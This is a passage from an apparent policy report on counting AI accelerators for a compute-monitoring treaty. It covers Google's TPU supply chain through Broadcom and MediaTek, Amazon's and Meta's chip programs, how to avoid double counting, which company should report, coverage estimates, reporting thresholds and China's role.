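Epoch AI's *Changelog* shows how much such assumptions can change the result. In January 2026, Epoch revised its production mix and margins after comments from experts. The estimated number of TPUs rose only 5 percent, but their estimated computing power rose 36 percent, because the new version had Google moving to faster chips sooner. The revision would have made little difference to a monitoring body that counted packages, but one that counted H100-equivalents would have had to raise its TPU total for Google by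 more than a third, even though only the estimates had changed.

Broadcom's newer results allow a rough test of the method. In the quarter to August 2, 2026, Broadcom had $16.7 billion of AI chip revenue, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026), and 73 percent of it, about $12.2 billion, came from custom accelerators. If all of those accelerators had been Ironwoods sold at $12,000 each, Broadcom would have shipped about 1 million. Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 is a fifth lower, even though it covers a calendar quarter that ended two months later, when shipments were probably higher.

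Several things could explain the gap. Some of the revenue came from other customers, the 8i probably costs more than an Ironwood, and Broadcom now sells some TPUs inside complete racks. In *TPUv7*, published by SemiAnalysis, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) valued 400,000 Ironwoods in finished racks at about $10 billion, or $25,000 per chip. If Broadcom booked the full $10 billion as accelerator revenue, an outsider who divided it by $12,000 per chip would count 833,000 chips instead of 400,000.

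Broadcom could settle all of this from its order book, without revealing prices or margins.

### MediaTek and the other suppliers

Epoch AI's figure of 800,000 TPUs covers only those that come from Broadcom. For the 8t, Google also works with MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip company best known for phone processors. ServerNews' *Заказы Google помогут MediaTek резко усилить позиции на рынке ИИ ASIC*, a Russian news article, summarizes a report by the research firm Counterpoint on how the two companies divide the work. Google designs the die that does the computing and buys the high-bandwidth memory itself, and MediaTek provides the die that handles the chip's connections to the outside.

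Counterpoint says Broadcom normally buys the memory and adds 15 to 20 percent to its price. According to CRN, Broadcom said on its September call that it supplies no memory to customers, which does not fit easily with this. Tan may have meant the ordinary memory in servers. To check reports by comparing TPU counts with memory deliveries, inspectors need to know whose name is on the delivery notes.

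Broadcom probably shipped nearly all of Google's new TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Broadcom's Hock Tan said in September that the 8i was shipping ahead of MediaTek's 8t, and Counterpoint expected 8t production to start only late in the year, with about 400,000 chips in 2026. But Ming-Chi Kuo, a Taiwanese supply-chain analyst, expects MediaTek to supply 45 to 50 percent of the 8 to 9 million TPUs he forecasts for 2027, according to the 聯合新聞網 news report *Google壯大搶輝達地盤 TPU出貨看到2029年 聯發科、博通受惠*. On those figures, a count based on Broadcom alone would miss 3.6 to 4.5 million chips that year.

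Broadcom's numbers could also be misleading about whether Google's output is rising or falling. According to Tradingcenter.it's *Google, Kuo segnala un taglio del 20% ai TPU Broadcom*, Kuo reported on November 20 that Google had cut its planned 2027 deliveries of the Broadcom-designed 8i by about a million chips, or 20 percent, and was shifting towards the 8t. Google has not confirmed this. If he is right, Broadcom would report about a million fewer chips that year, even though Google's total output might not fall.

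Google has signed an agreement with Marvell, a rival of Broadcom, that includes some TPU work, and its tenth-generation TPU is to use several suppliers, according to Liu (2026) in *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role*. Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's chip business, declined to tell Bloomberg what either Marvell or MediaTek does for TPUs. An outsider adding up the suppliers' shipments could not be sure the list of suppliers was complete.

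Forecasts of Google's TPU shipments in 2028, a year for which it is already signing contracts, differ by more than a factor of two. Kuo expects 14 to 15 million. The bank Mizuho expects more than 35 million, up from 2.4 million in 2025 and 4.3 million in 2026, according to 鉅亨網's *TPU海嘯來襲！谷歌自研晶片將衝3500萬顆 HBM、聯發科與博通迎重估*, a Taiwanese financial news report. That report also reverses the roles of the two suppliers, giving Broadcom the training chip and MediaTek the inference chip, which is a reason to trust it less. But Kuo's figure is an outsider's estimate too.

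### Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia

Amazon has two lines of accelerators. Trainium is the main one, and Inferentia is an older line for running models. Trainium3 became generally available in December 2025, but the best evidence about volume is for Trainium2, which launched a year earlier. Annapurna Labs, a chip designer that Amazon owns, develops both lines with help from Marvell and from Alchip, a Taiwanese design company.

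These partners earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom does from TPUs. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, which Epoch AI finds plausible because Amazon does much of the work itself. No supplier therefore reports a figure like Broadcom's custom-chip revenue that outsiders could use to estimate the number of chips. It is also less clear who places the orders at TSMC than it is for Google's chips.

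The remaining sources are Amazon's own statements and its buildings. Epoch AI first used satellite images of the buildings, along with Amazon's remarks, to estimate that a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, held about 714,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025 and one in Madison, Mississippi, held about 320,000. Both sites serve Anthropic. Epoch AI had to guess how many chips were elsewhere, so it assumed that the two sites held 70 to 85 percent of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips and that Anthropic used 60 to 90 percent of all Trainium2 chips. Its model gave a total of 1.9 million, with a range from 1.3 to 2.7 million.

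In February 2026 Amazon told investors that more than 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". If Epoch AI's figures for the two sites are right, those sites held about 74 percent of the total. Epoch AI's assumptions allowed for at most 77 percent (85 percent of 90 percent), so 74 percent was near its upper limit. The satellite work was consistent with Amazon's number. The error came from the guess about chips outside the two sites, and that part of the estimate would also have to account for any chips a state was hiding.

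A Trainium2 is about two-thirds as fast as an H100, so 1.4 million of them come to roughly 930,000 H100-equivalents. Estimates of 2024 production of Amazon's older chips range from about 200,000 to 1 million. These chips are about 30 percent as fast as a Trainium2, so even the higher number would add no more than about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Trainium3 could matter more, but Epoch AI left it out of its model because the only useful figure was a year-old bank forecast of about 180,000 chips in 2025.

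Outsiders can rent Trainium through Amazon's cloud, and Anthropic is by far the largest customer. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud between May 2026 and April 2036, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), though Anthropic's filing does not divide the sum between Trainium and other chips. Amazon appears so far to keep ownership of the hardware. If that holds, Trainium is the simplest of the large programs to report on, because one company designs the chips, owns them and knows which building they are in. Selling Trainium racks to other companies would complicate reporting, as selling TPUs has for Google.

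### Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA

Much less is known about the other two programs. Microsoft introduced Maia 200 in January 2026 and rates it at more than 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which would make it about 2.5 H100-equivalents. Marvell has been a partner on Maia, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), and TSMC makes the chips. Microsoft uses Maia mainly to run its own services, so a customer may use a model running on a Maia chip without renting the chip. Anthropic's contract with Microsoft, worth at least $44.9 billion, is for Nvidia GPUs.

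Meta has used its own accelerators, called MTIA (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator), in its data centers. In March 2026 it presented a series from MTIA 300 to MTIA 500 for use through 2027. Broadcom helps Meta design the chips and supplies them. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said in September that he expected production shipments of an MTIA chip for inference and recommendation (choosing which posts and advertisements people see) in the quarter that began in August.

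Neither Microsoft nor Meta publishes regular counts of its chips, and Epoch AI leaves both programs out of its totals, explaining that they produce far fewer chips than it counts for Google and Amazon. That was sensible for a study of the industry's size at the end of 2025. An agreement covering clusters of 16 H100-equivalents would still need the numbers, since seven chips as fast as the Maia 200 would make such a cluster.

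Meta spent $987 million with Broadcom in 2024, which gives a crude upper limit on the number of MTIA chips it received that year. If all of that money had bought chips at $2,700 each, Epoch AI's median price for Google's cheapest TPU of the time, Meta would have received about 366,000. At $6,000 each, the price of the more powerful TPU, the number would be 165,000. MTIA's real price is not public, and some of the money probably paid for development work, so the true number could be far lower. Meta and Broadcom each have that number in their records.

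### TPUs in other companies' buildings

Google has rented TPUs to cloud customers since 2018, and those chips stay in its own data centers. In 2025 TPUs also began to go to other companies. According to Patel and colleagues, Anthropic would rent 600,000 of its first million TPUs through Google's cloud and buy the other 400,000 directly from Broadcom as finished racks. Fluidstack, a small cloud company, would set up and maintain the racks, and TeraWulf and Cipher Mining, which had built their business on cryptocurrency mining, would provide the buildings.

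Ownership later became more complicated. AI XPV Platform, a company that borrows from investors led by the asset manager Apollo, buys TPU racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years, according to Epoch AI. The investors committed $34.5 billion for systems that draw more than a gigawatt. In October 2026, four financial firms agreed to fund another new company, which will buy $63 billion of chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic from 2027, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, citing Fortune.

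One of these TPUs could involve six companies: Google designed it, Broadcom had it made and sold it, a financing company owns it, Anthropic uses it, Fluidstack looks after it and TeraWulf houses it. The financing company exists to hold debt and equipment and may have no engineers to read the serial numbers, so a register that relied on owners would depend on Anthropic or Fluidstack to fill in the entries.

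In April 2026 Broadcom disclosed that it would supply Anthropic with about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity starting in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*. By September Tan expected Broadcom to deliver 5 gigawatts in 2027, on top of 1 gigawatt in 2026, and thought Anthropic would become its largest customer for custom accelerators. Anthropic's filing lists about $161.2 billion of rent on equipment leases with Broadcom and, separately, at least $114.5 billion of TPU capacity from Google.

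Smaller or newer TPU customers include Apple, Meta, Oracle and Jump Trading, a financial firm that has thousands of the chips. Oracle plans to offer TPUs to its own cloud customers in 2027, although Google is a rival. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research group, estimates that TPU sales outside Google's cloud, including related hardware and software, will grow from $12 billion in 2026 to more than $135 billion in 2028.

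Kuo expects OpenAI to buy about 12 million TPUs outright over 2028 and 2029, and Anthropic to lease or buy about 14 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *More Pain For NVDA?*. He forecasts a total of 30 to 33 million TPUs for the two years, which would leave only 13 to 21 percent for Google and its other customers. One analyst's forecast for 2029 is weak evidence, and some of Anthropic's leased chips may sit in Google's buildings. But if he is roughly right, most TPUs will no longer be "in-house" chips within three years, and Google will be a merchant designer on the scale of Nvidia a few years ago.

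### The same 800,000 chips, declared twice

Suppose an agreement required "companies that make or supply AI accelerators" to declare their output. Google and Broadcom could each reasonably think this applied to them. If both truthfully declared the 800,000 TPUs of the third quarter of 2026, a monitoring body that added the declarations would get 1.6 million, overcounting by 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100-equivalents.

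Inspectors would then look for 800,000 TPUs that do not exist. A state that had hidden 50,000 TPUs could also blame the shortfall on double counting, and the claim would be easy to believe because there would be 16 duplicates for every hidden chip.

The same wording could also lead to undercounting. Google could decide that Broadcom was the supplier, Broadcom could decide that it was only a contractor for Google, and neither would report. The total would again be off by 800,000 chips, but this time too low. This is the worse error for an agreement, because nobody would know to look for the missing chips.

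Comparing the two declarations and keeping one of them works only while one supplier serves one buyer. Suppose that in one quarter Broadcom ships 800,000 TPUs, with 500,000 going to Google and 300,000 to a financing company that leases them to Anthropic, while MediaTek ships another 200,000 to Google. This split is invented, but each of the routes exists or soon will.

| Company | What it would declare | TPUs |
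|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Chips it shipped | 800,000 |
| MediaTek | Chips it shipped | 200,000 |
| Google | Chips it received | 700,000 |
| Financing company | Chips it owns | 300,000 |
| Anthropic | Chips it leases | 300,000 |
| Sum of declarations | | 2,300,000 |
| TPUs that exist | | 1,000,000 |

Keeping only the largest declaration gives 800,000, which is too low. Adding Google and Broadcom gives 1.5 million, which is too high. The correct answer comes from removing the chips that appear in both lists:

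chips made = Google's list + Broadcom's list − chips on both lists

That is 700,000 + 800,000 − 500,000 = 1,000,000. The 500,000 cannot be worked out from totals alone, so a monitoring body would need the identifier of every package.

Every list would have to use the same identifier for a given chip. Broadcom or the packaging plant gives the chip its number, while Google's inventory system may use a label for the board or the server. If the companies reported different labels for one chip, matching the lists would not reveal the overlap, and the total would still be wrong.

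Different reporting periods also cause false mismatches. Broadcom's fiscal quarter ends about two months before the calendar quarter of the same number. If output keeps growing at 65 percent a quarter, the count for the later period will be about 40 percent higher. Broadcom might correctly declare 573,000 TPUs for its third quarter while Google correctly declares 800,000 for the calendar third quarter. Chip identifiers with shipping dates would resolve the discrepancy, since each chip would eventually appear in both lists.

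### One reporter for each chip

Matching removes duplicate reports after the fact, but companies also need to know whether they have a duty to report. An agreement needs a rule that makes exactly one company responsible for reporting each chip, and the best candidate is the designer. Google would report every package built to a TPU design, no matter who ordered, shipped or bought it.

The main reason to have the designer report is that an accelerator has one designer but may have several suppliers. Google would report chips from Broadcom, MediaTek and any supplier it adds later, so nobody outside would need a complete list of its partners. The rule would also treat Google the same way as Nvidia, which reports its own designs and would not expect TSMC or a packaging plant to do so. Epoch AI already attributes chips this way. Its *Methodology* for chip component data assigns the wafers, memory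 and packaging in TPUs and Trainium to Google and Amazon, not to Broadcom, Marvell or Alchip.

A shipment defined as a package leaving the designer's control would not include a TPU that Broadcom sells straight to Anthropic's financing company, because Google may never have possession of the chip. To cover such sales, the definition would have to treat a custom-chip supplier as acting for the designer. Sending a TPU from Broadcom to Google would then not count as a shipment, but sending it from either company to a data center or an outside buyer would.

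Such a definition also handles stock correctly. Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors in October that it builds up an inventory of TPU systems to fill signed contracts and is paid on delivery. Those systems would count as stock until they left for the customer, wherever they were stored.

Google would need Broadcom's sales data to file a complete report, and it should be able to get them. Anthropic's April 2026 agreement for TPU capacity was with both Google and Broadcom (Anthropic 2026), so Google was at least a party to the largest of the direct deals. The rule could also require suppliers to send the designer a list of what they ship. A newcomer such as OpenAI, which had its first chip made only this year, might prefer to let Broadcom file on its behalf. That would do no harm as long as the designer stayed liable for the filing.

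The strongest alternative is to make the supplier responsible for reporting. Broadcom has production records and invoices that its auditors check, and as the seller it has less reason than the chips' user to leave any out. According to Tom's Hardware, Broadcom and Marvell hold roughly 95 percent of the market for co-designing custom accelerators, so reports from these two companies might cover nearly every program. Supplier reporting would have been the better rule for the chips of 2025.

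The definition of "supplier" is becoming harder to apply. For the 8t, Google designs the main die and buys the memory, and MediaTek provides a smaller die, so it is unclear which of them supplies the finished package. A company that wanted to avoid reporting could divide the work until no partner met the definition, and Amazon could do so easily because it already does much of the work itself. A reporting duty on the designer would still apply however the work was divided, because someone must decide on the chip's overall design.

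The buyer knows things that Google and Broadcom don't, especially where the machine is now. But if buyers' declarations were the only source, a buyer could leave its chips out of the total by not declaring them, and no independent count would reveal the omission. The leases add to the problem because the financing company and Anthropic could each claim to be the buyer. Buyers' declarations belong in the register of who holds what, which the draft treaty already requires, and should be left out of the production total.

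Packaging plants have an advantage over all three, because each finished chip leaves one plant once, so a count there would not depend on deciding who the designer is. However, plant operators do not know who ends up with the chips, and the number of plants to cover will grow, since Google plans to have Intel package some of its next generation. The treaty difficulties over Taiwan would also apply to most of the plants.

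The designer's weakness as a source is that it has a stake in what it reports. Google would be reporting the TPUs in its own data centers, and an agreement might limit its computing power. Broadcom should therefore file its own list of identifiers as a check, marked as a confirming report so that nobody adds it to the total. In the example, Google would report 1,000,000 TPUs, Broadcom would confirm 800,000 of them and MediaTek the other 200,000. A package on a supplier's list but not on Google's would need an explanation.

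The check is weaker for a designer with fewer suppliers. Whichever of Amazon's partners handles the finished Trainium chips might have to confirm Amazon's count. If Amazon also took that work in-house, only the packaging plant and the memory companies could confirm the count.

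## How much of the world's AI computing power designers' reports would cover

Some designers would not report to a monitoring body, because they are small, new or based in a country outside the agreement. Coverage measures how much of the world's new computing power the other designers' reports would include:

coverage = computing power from reporting designers ÷ (computing power from all tracked designers + an estimate for untracked ones)

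Each term is the number of H100-equivalents delivered in the same period. The tracked designers are those whose sales Epoch AI estimates. Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei account for nearly all of the tracked total. The sixth tracked designer, Cambricon, sold about 29,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, roughly 0.2 percent of the year's total, too few to affect the results. Untracked chips include those of Meta, Microsoft and many start-ups.

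### Each designer's share

Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the fourth quarter of 2025, or 65.5 percent of the five designers' total, according to Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google followed with 976,000, AMD with 226,000, Amazon with 221,000 and Huawei with 132,000.

Epoch AI's spending data reproduce the Nvidia number. Buyers spent $15.5 billion on GB200 chips that quarter and $32 billion on GB300s. At Epoch AI's prices of $37,000 and $43,000, that comes to about 419,000 and 745,000 chips, each 2.53 times as fast as an H100. Together they make 2.94 million H100-equivalents, and older chips add about 20,000. The match suggests that the chart uses Epoch AI's model and so isn't independent evidence that the model is right.

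The earliest year with data for all five designers is 2024. The totals in the table are sums of Epoch AI's quarterly figures, except for Amazon's total, because Amazon's quarterly figures date from before Epoch AI cut its Trainium2 estimate. Epoch AI now estimates that Amazon received about 300,000 Trainium2 chips in 2024, plus between 200,000 and 1 million older chips. Together, these amount to 240,000 to 394,000 H100-equivalents, and the table uses the midpoint.

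| Designer | 2024 (H100-equivalents) | Share | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 3,324,000 | 65% | 2,960,000 | 66% |
| Google | 728,000 | 14% | 976,000 | 22% |
| AMD | 547,000 | 11% | 226,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | 317,000 | 6% | 221,000 | 5% |
| Huawei | 180,000 | 4% | 132,000 | 3% |
| Total | 5,096,000 | | 4,515,000 | |

Nvidia's share of the total barely changed. Google's rose by about seven percentage points, and AMD's fell by most of that amount. But Nvidia's share of the computing power that it and Google made fell from 85 percent in 2023 to 82 percent in 2024 and 75 percent at the end of 2025.

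The same data give a total of about 13.7 million H100-equivalents for 2025, with Nvidia at 65 percent. That is 2.7 times the 2024 total, consistent with the growth Epoch AI reports in new computing power. Sales in 2024 and 2025 make up about 92 percent of everything sold since 2022, so two years of past records from designers would cover most of the chips in existence at the end of 2025.

There is less information about 2026. If the total grew 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, it would have risen from roughly 3.7 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2025 to about 9 million in the same quarter of 2026. The 2 million H100-equivalents in TPUs that Broadcom shipped that quarter would be 22 percent of the total, the same as Google's share at the end of 2025. If the total had only doubled, they would be 27 percent. Epoch AI sees some signs of slower growth but says they are not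 statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin. Nvidia's share may rise again now that it has booked Rubin sales, which it had not done by July 2026.

### Coverage as more designers report

Suppose the untracked chips are a fraction *u* of the world total. The tracked chips are then the remaining 1 − *u*, and the formula becomes:

coverage = reporting designers' share of the tracked total × (1 − u)

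The table adds one designer at a time. The last three columns repeat the calculation for the fourth quarter of 2025 with different amounts of untracked computing power.

| Who reports | 2024, none untracked | Q4 2025, none untracked | 2% untracked | 5% untracked | 10% untracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 65% | 66% | 64% | 62% | 59% |
| + Google | 80% | 87% | 85% | 83% | 78% |
| + Amazon | 86% | 92% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
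| + AMD | 96% | 97% | 95% | 92% | 87% |
| + Huawei | 100% | 100% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

Google's report would add 22 percentage points, more than the other three companies' reports combined. Nvidia and Google together accounted for a larger share of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 than in 2024, even though more companies were making their own chips.

A rule that covered only merchant designers would have become less useful over the same period, because Nvidia and AMD's share of tracked computing power fell from 76 percent in 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. It would now miss more than a quarter of new computing power, before counting any untracked chips.

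These percentages depend on Epoch AI's estimates, which could be off by about half in either direction. If Google's actual output were one and a half times the estimate, Nvidia's share would fall from 66 to 59 percent. If it were two-thirds of the estimate, Nvidia's share would rise to 71 percent. Once Google also reports, this uncertainty hardly matters, because the two companies together cover 86 to 88 percent in either case. Each new report replaces an estimate with a count, and the remaining uncertainty comes from the companies that don't report.

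### How much is untracked

Epoch AI believes the chips it does not track are "likely <10%" of the world's AI computing power. It bases this on limited research into individual companies, industry estimates, and data about memory and packaging. It also argues that people would be hearing more about any other company whose chip business had grown as large as AMD's or Amazon's. This is reasonable for public companies, but AMD and Amazon each had only about 5 percent of the market at the end of 2025, so several smaller programs could go unnoticed. The argument is weaker for a program that a government wanted to hide.

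Spending data offer a rough check. TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026), a summary by a semiconductor research firm, puts the market for AI processors and accelerator cards at $58 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Buyers spent about $51 billion that quarter on the chips in Epoch AI's data. The $7 billion difference is 12 to 13 percent of the market, but it might include ordinary processors sold for AI work, and TechInsights and Epoch AI may price chips differently. Packaging data for 2025 suggest a similar upper limit, since companies other than Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon accounted for at most 13 percent of TSMC's CoWoS packaging, including any unused capacity.

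Estimating the omitted companies one by one suggests a smaller number. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips, most of them probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. If there were 500,000, each a fifth as fast as an H100, they would equal 100,000 H100s. Intel hoped to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 accelerators in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 on paper, but Epoch AI doubts that it did. Even if Intel had met its target, the two programs together would have been about 2.5 percent of the 2025 total. Microsoft, the start-ups and the smaller Chinese designers would add to that.

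So 2 to 5 percent seems more likely than 10 percent for 2025. The share may be higher in 2026 and 2027 because several new programs are starting production.

### New and untracked programs

| Program | Stage in late 2026 | Public information about volume |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Jalapeno | Shipping from Broadcom | 1.3 gigawatts committed for 2027 |
| Two unnamed Broadcom customers | First shipments due in late 2026 | $6 billion of orders by June |
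| Tesla and SpaceX | Own factory planned for 2028 | No count of data center chips |
| Cerebras | Selling systems, with OpenAI as a major customer | Little |
| Groq | Nvidia has largely absorbed it | About $500 million of revenue expected for 2025 |
| Huawei | Mass production | About 800,000 chips in 2025 |
| Cambricon | Mass production, with a new model due in the second half of 2026 | Target of 500,000 chips for 2026 |
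| Alibaba and Baidu | Chips in use in their own clouds | Not in Epoch AI's data |

OpenAI's chip is the most important newcomer. Broadcom began shipping it in the quarter that ended on August 2, 2026, according to CRN. Broadcom's Hock Tan told investors in June that OpenAI is contractually committed to deploying 1.3 gigawatts of it in 2027, as part of a plan for 10 gigawatts by 2029 (MarketBeat, *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

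The chip's speed is not public, so its computing power has to be estimated from its power use. If it delivered the same speed per watt as an H100, 1.3 gigawatts would be about 900,000 H100-equivalents. At the efficiency of Nvidia's GB200, it would be about 1.6 million. Tan says the chip outperforms Blackwell at running models, which would put it near or above the higher figure, but he has a financial interest in selling it. Both estimates would be lower if the 1.3 gigawatts included cooling and other building loads.

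The world's output would reach about 86 million H100-equivalents in 2027 if it kept growing 2.5-fold a year from the 2025 total. OpenAI's chips would then be 1 to 2 percent of new computing power, which is still more than the whole world added in 2022.

Broadcom's two unnamed customers had ordered $6 billion of products by June. If spent entirely on accelerators, that would buy about 370,000 H100-equivalents at what Nvidia's customers paid per unit of speed in late 2025, or about 1.2 million at Epoch AI's estimated price for Google's Ironwood. Some of the money probably pays for networking equipment instead. Broadcom knows who the customers are, so its confirming list could alert a monitoring body to a designer that had not registered.

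Other AI developers may matter less as sources of reports than their chip spending suggests. Tan expects to deliver nearly four times as many gigawatts of chips to Anthropic in 2027 as to OpenAI, but Anthropic's chips are TPUs, so Google would report them. Broadcom's custom-chip business can therefore grow quickly without adding many designers to the list.

Tesla designs chips for its cars, and Epoch AI excludes automotive chips from its counts. Tesla's chips would enter those counts if its planned Terafab factory with SpaceX produced data center accelerators in volume. A reporting rule for data center chips would also have to cover chips meant for cars, because a company could install the same chip in a server.

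Cerebras makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer, so one has many times the computing power of an H100. Even a few thousand could add up to a large amount of computing power but look insignificant in a count of packages. Groq told investors it expected about $500 million of revenue in 2025, which would buy roughly 30,000 H100-equivalents at Nvidia's prices per unit of speed. Nvidia has since largely absorbed the company, so Nvidia's report may cover future Groq products. Epoch AI knows of no public sales figures for SambaNova, another established start-up.

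### Huawei and the other Chinese designers

Estimates of Huawei's output vary more than those for any other large program. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of the older Ascend 910B and 653,000 of the newer 910C. The research firm Bernstein expected 350,000 of each, and the US Commerce Department said 200,000 Ascend chips in total. These estimates come to about 550,000, 390,000 and at most 150,000 H100-equivalents, respectively.

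The sources may disagree partly because they counted different chips. Huawei relied on processor dies from TSMC until the United States tightened its export rules, and Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department counted only chips made entirely within China. Epoch AI estimated about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 450,000 to 620,000. The interval depends heavily on Epoch AI's confidence in SemiAnalysis's estimate, which was the most detailed. If the Commerce Department's figure covered all of Huawei's chips, the true number would be far below the interval.

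Cambricon sold about 110,000 of its main model in 2025 and planned to make 500,000 chips in 2026. Up to 300,000 of those would be the Siyuan 590 and its successor, the 690. If all 300,000 were only as fast as the 590, they would equal about 78,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three times the 2025 figure. The 690 should raise that, but Cambricon planned to start producing it at scale only in the second half of the year.

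Alibaba and Baidu also design accelerators. Epoch AI does not estimate their output or discuss it in its list of omissions, which it says is not exhaustive. Because these companies can install the chips in their own clouds, outsiders may have no sales revenue figures from which to estimate output, as with Amazon's Trainium.

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, may have an in-house chip program that relies on an American supplier, Broadcom. Counterpoint Research's *Custom XPUs Driving Broadcom’s Growth into 2026 and Beyond* (2025) said that Broadcom's three custom-chip customers at the time were believed to be Google, Meta and ByteDance. If ByteDance is a customer, Broadcom would have records of its accelerators even if China did not join the agreement.

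### The number of designers and their weight

Coverage can be high even if many designers don't report, as long as those designers make little of the world's AI computing power. Suppose the five tracked designers report a combined 4.5 million H100-equivalents for a quarter, and ten new companies that make 5,000 each do not report. The ten companies are two-thirds of all designers but make only about 1 percent of the computing power, so coverage is about 99 percent. If the ten small companies reported and a company the size of Google did not, fourteen of the fifteen designers would be reporting, but coverage would be only about 79 percent.

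A monitoring body should therefore look first for any designer that could be large. New programs usually start small, but they can grow quickly because the custom-chip suppliers and foundries they use already have the factories and staff. OpenAI's chip went from first shipments in mid-2026 to a commitment for roughly a million H100-equivalents or more in 2027.

High coverage can still leave out a lot of chips, however. The number missing is:

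unreported computing power = world total × (1 − coverage)

The ten small companies would leave 50,000 H100-equivalents a quarter unreported. That is 1 percent of the total, but on the assumptions in the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues, those chips could exceed its upper limit on training in less than six hours. As world output grows, coverage would have to keep rising to hold the unreported amount steady. Coverage of 99 percent would miss about 140,000 H100-equivalents in a year like 2025 and about 860,000 in 2027, if output kept growing 2.5-fold a year.

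### Thresholds for reporting

Most proposals do not say how small a designer must be to be exempt. A threshold could depend on how much a company makes, how fast its chips are, or both.

A company threshold would exempt small firms and be simple to apply to today's largest designers. A threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents a year would have covered Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei in 2025 but not Cambricon, while a threshold of 20,000 would have covered Cambricon too. The threshold has to be in H100-equivalents because a limit in packages would count a Cerebras wafer the same as a small inference chip.

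The chips that a company threshold can miss are limited by a simple product:

most that exempt companies could make = number of exempt companies × threshold

Thirty companies each making just under 20,000 H100-equivalents would together make nearly 600,000, about 4 percent of the 2025 total. The real amount would probably be much smaller, since few companies would be so close to the limit. But a company could stay below the limit by dividing production among subsidiaries, so the rule would have to add up all production under common ownership.

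A company threshold also takes effect too late for a fast-growing program. If the reporting duty began only after a full year above the limit, OpenAI could deliver most of its 2027 chips before its first report was due. Starting the duty when a company orders enough wafers or packaging to pass the limit would solve this, because designers place those orders well before delivery.

The threshold should probably stay fixed as the market grows. A threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents was 0.7 percent of world output in 2025 and would be about 0.1 percent of projected output for 2027. Raising it to keep the percentage constant would exempt more and more computing power, even though a dangerous training run would not need more chips as the market grew.

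A speed threshold exempts slow chips, however many a company makes. According to Epoch AI's data, a rule that required designers to report only chips at least half as fast as an H100 would have exempted about half of all the accelerators sold in 2024 and roughly 18 percent of their computing power. Google would have benefited most. Its two fifth-generation TPUs ran at about 20 and 46 percent of an H100's speed, so it could have left out 73 percent of its computing power that year. The same rule would have missed well under 1 percent of the tracked total at the end of 2025, because designers had moved to faster chips.

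That improvement might not last once the threshold became law. Nvidia responded to a US limit on chip speed with the H20, and it sold nearly a million of them in 2024, according to Epoch AI. An H20 has about 15 percent of an H100's speed, so about 107 of them equal 16 H100-equivalents, the draft treaty's limit for an undeclared cluster. A buyer who needed more computing power could buy more chips.

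A speed threshold also leaves out memory and the connections between chips, so a chip could fall below it and still be good at running models. Epoch AI's newer measure of inference performance includes both. By that measure, the world's capacity for running AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power measured by 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold.

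The two thresholds work better together. Designers could add up all their chips above a low speed, say a tenth of an H100, and report if the total exceeded the company threshold. The low minimum would include the H20 and Google's older TPUs but exclude the small embedded chips that Cambricon counts in its published sales. Powerful gaming GPUs would be the main difficulty. They can run AI models, but Epoch AI excludes them, and Nvidia sells them to consumers whose names it doesn't know. Nvidia could report how many it makes without naming the buyers.

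### With China and without it

An agreement without China would lose little coverage, because Chinese designers' chips provide only a small share of the world's AI computing power. If every designer outside China had reported and no Chinese designer had, the reports would have covered about 97 percent of tracked computing power at the end of 2025, or about 92 percent of the total if another 5 percent was untracked.

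It would lose much more information about China itself. Epoch AI attributes all of Huawei's accelerators to Chinese customers because it has no evidence of significant sales abroad. The chips that designers knowingly delivered to the Chinese market were approximately as follows, in H100-equivalents:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's H20 | 144,000 | 80,000 |
| Huawei | 180,000 | 528,000 |
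| Cambricon | 7,000 | 29,000 |
| Share that reports from outside China would cover | 44% | 13% |

Reports from Nvidia would have covered almost half of the computing power delivered to China in 2024 but only about an eighth in 2025. The share fell because the United States banned exports of the H20 and Huawei increased its output. The table leaves out diverted chips, which Nvidia's records would probably list as sales elsewhere. It also leaves out 2026, when the share would depend on how many H200s Nvidia delivered to China.

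If China did not join the agreement, but American designers' reports were public or reached Beijing through another party, China would learn far more than the parties would. The reports would reveal most of the computing power in the United States. Washington would get almost nothing in return, because Huawei's quarterly output would still be known only from analysts' estimates, which differ more than threefold. It might then ask its designers to report only to the US government, which would leave other countries with no count at all.

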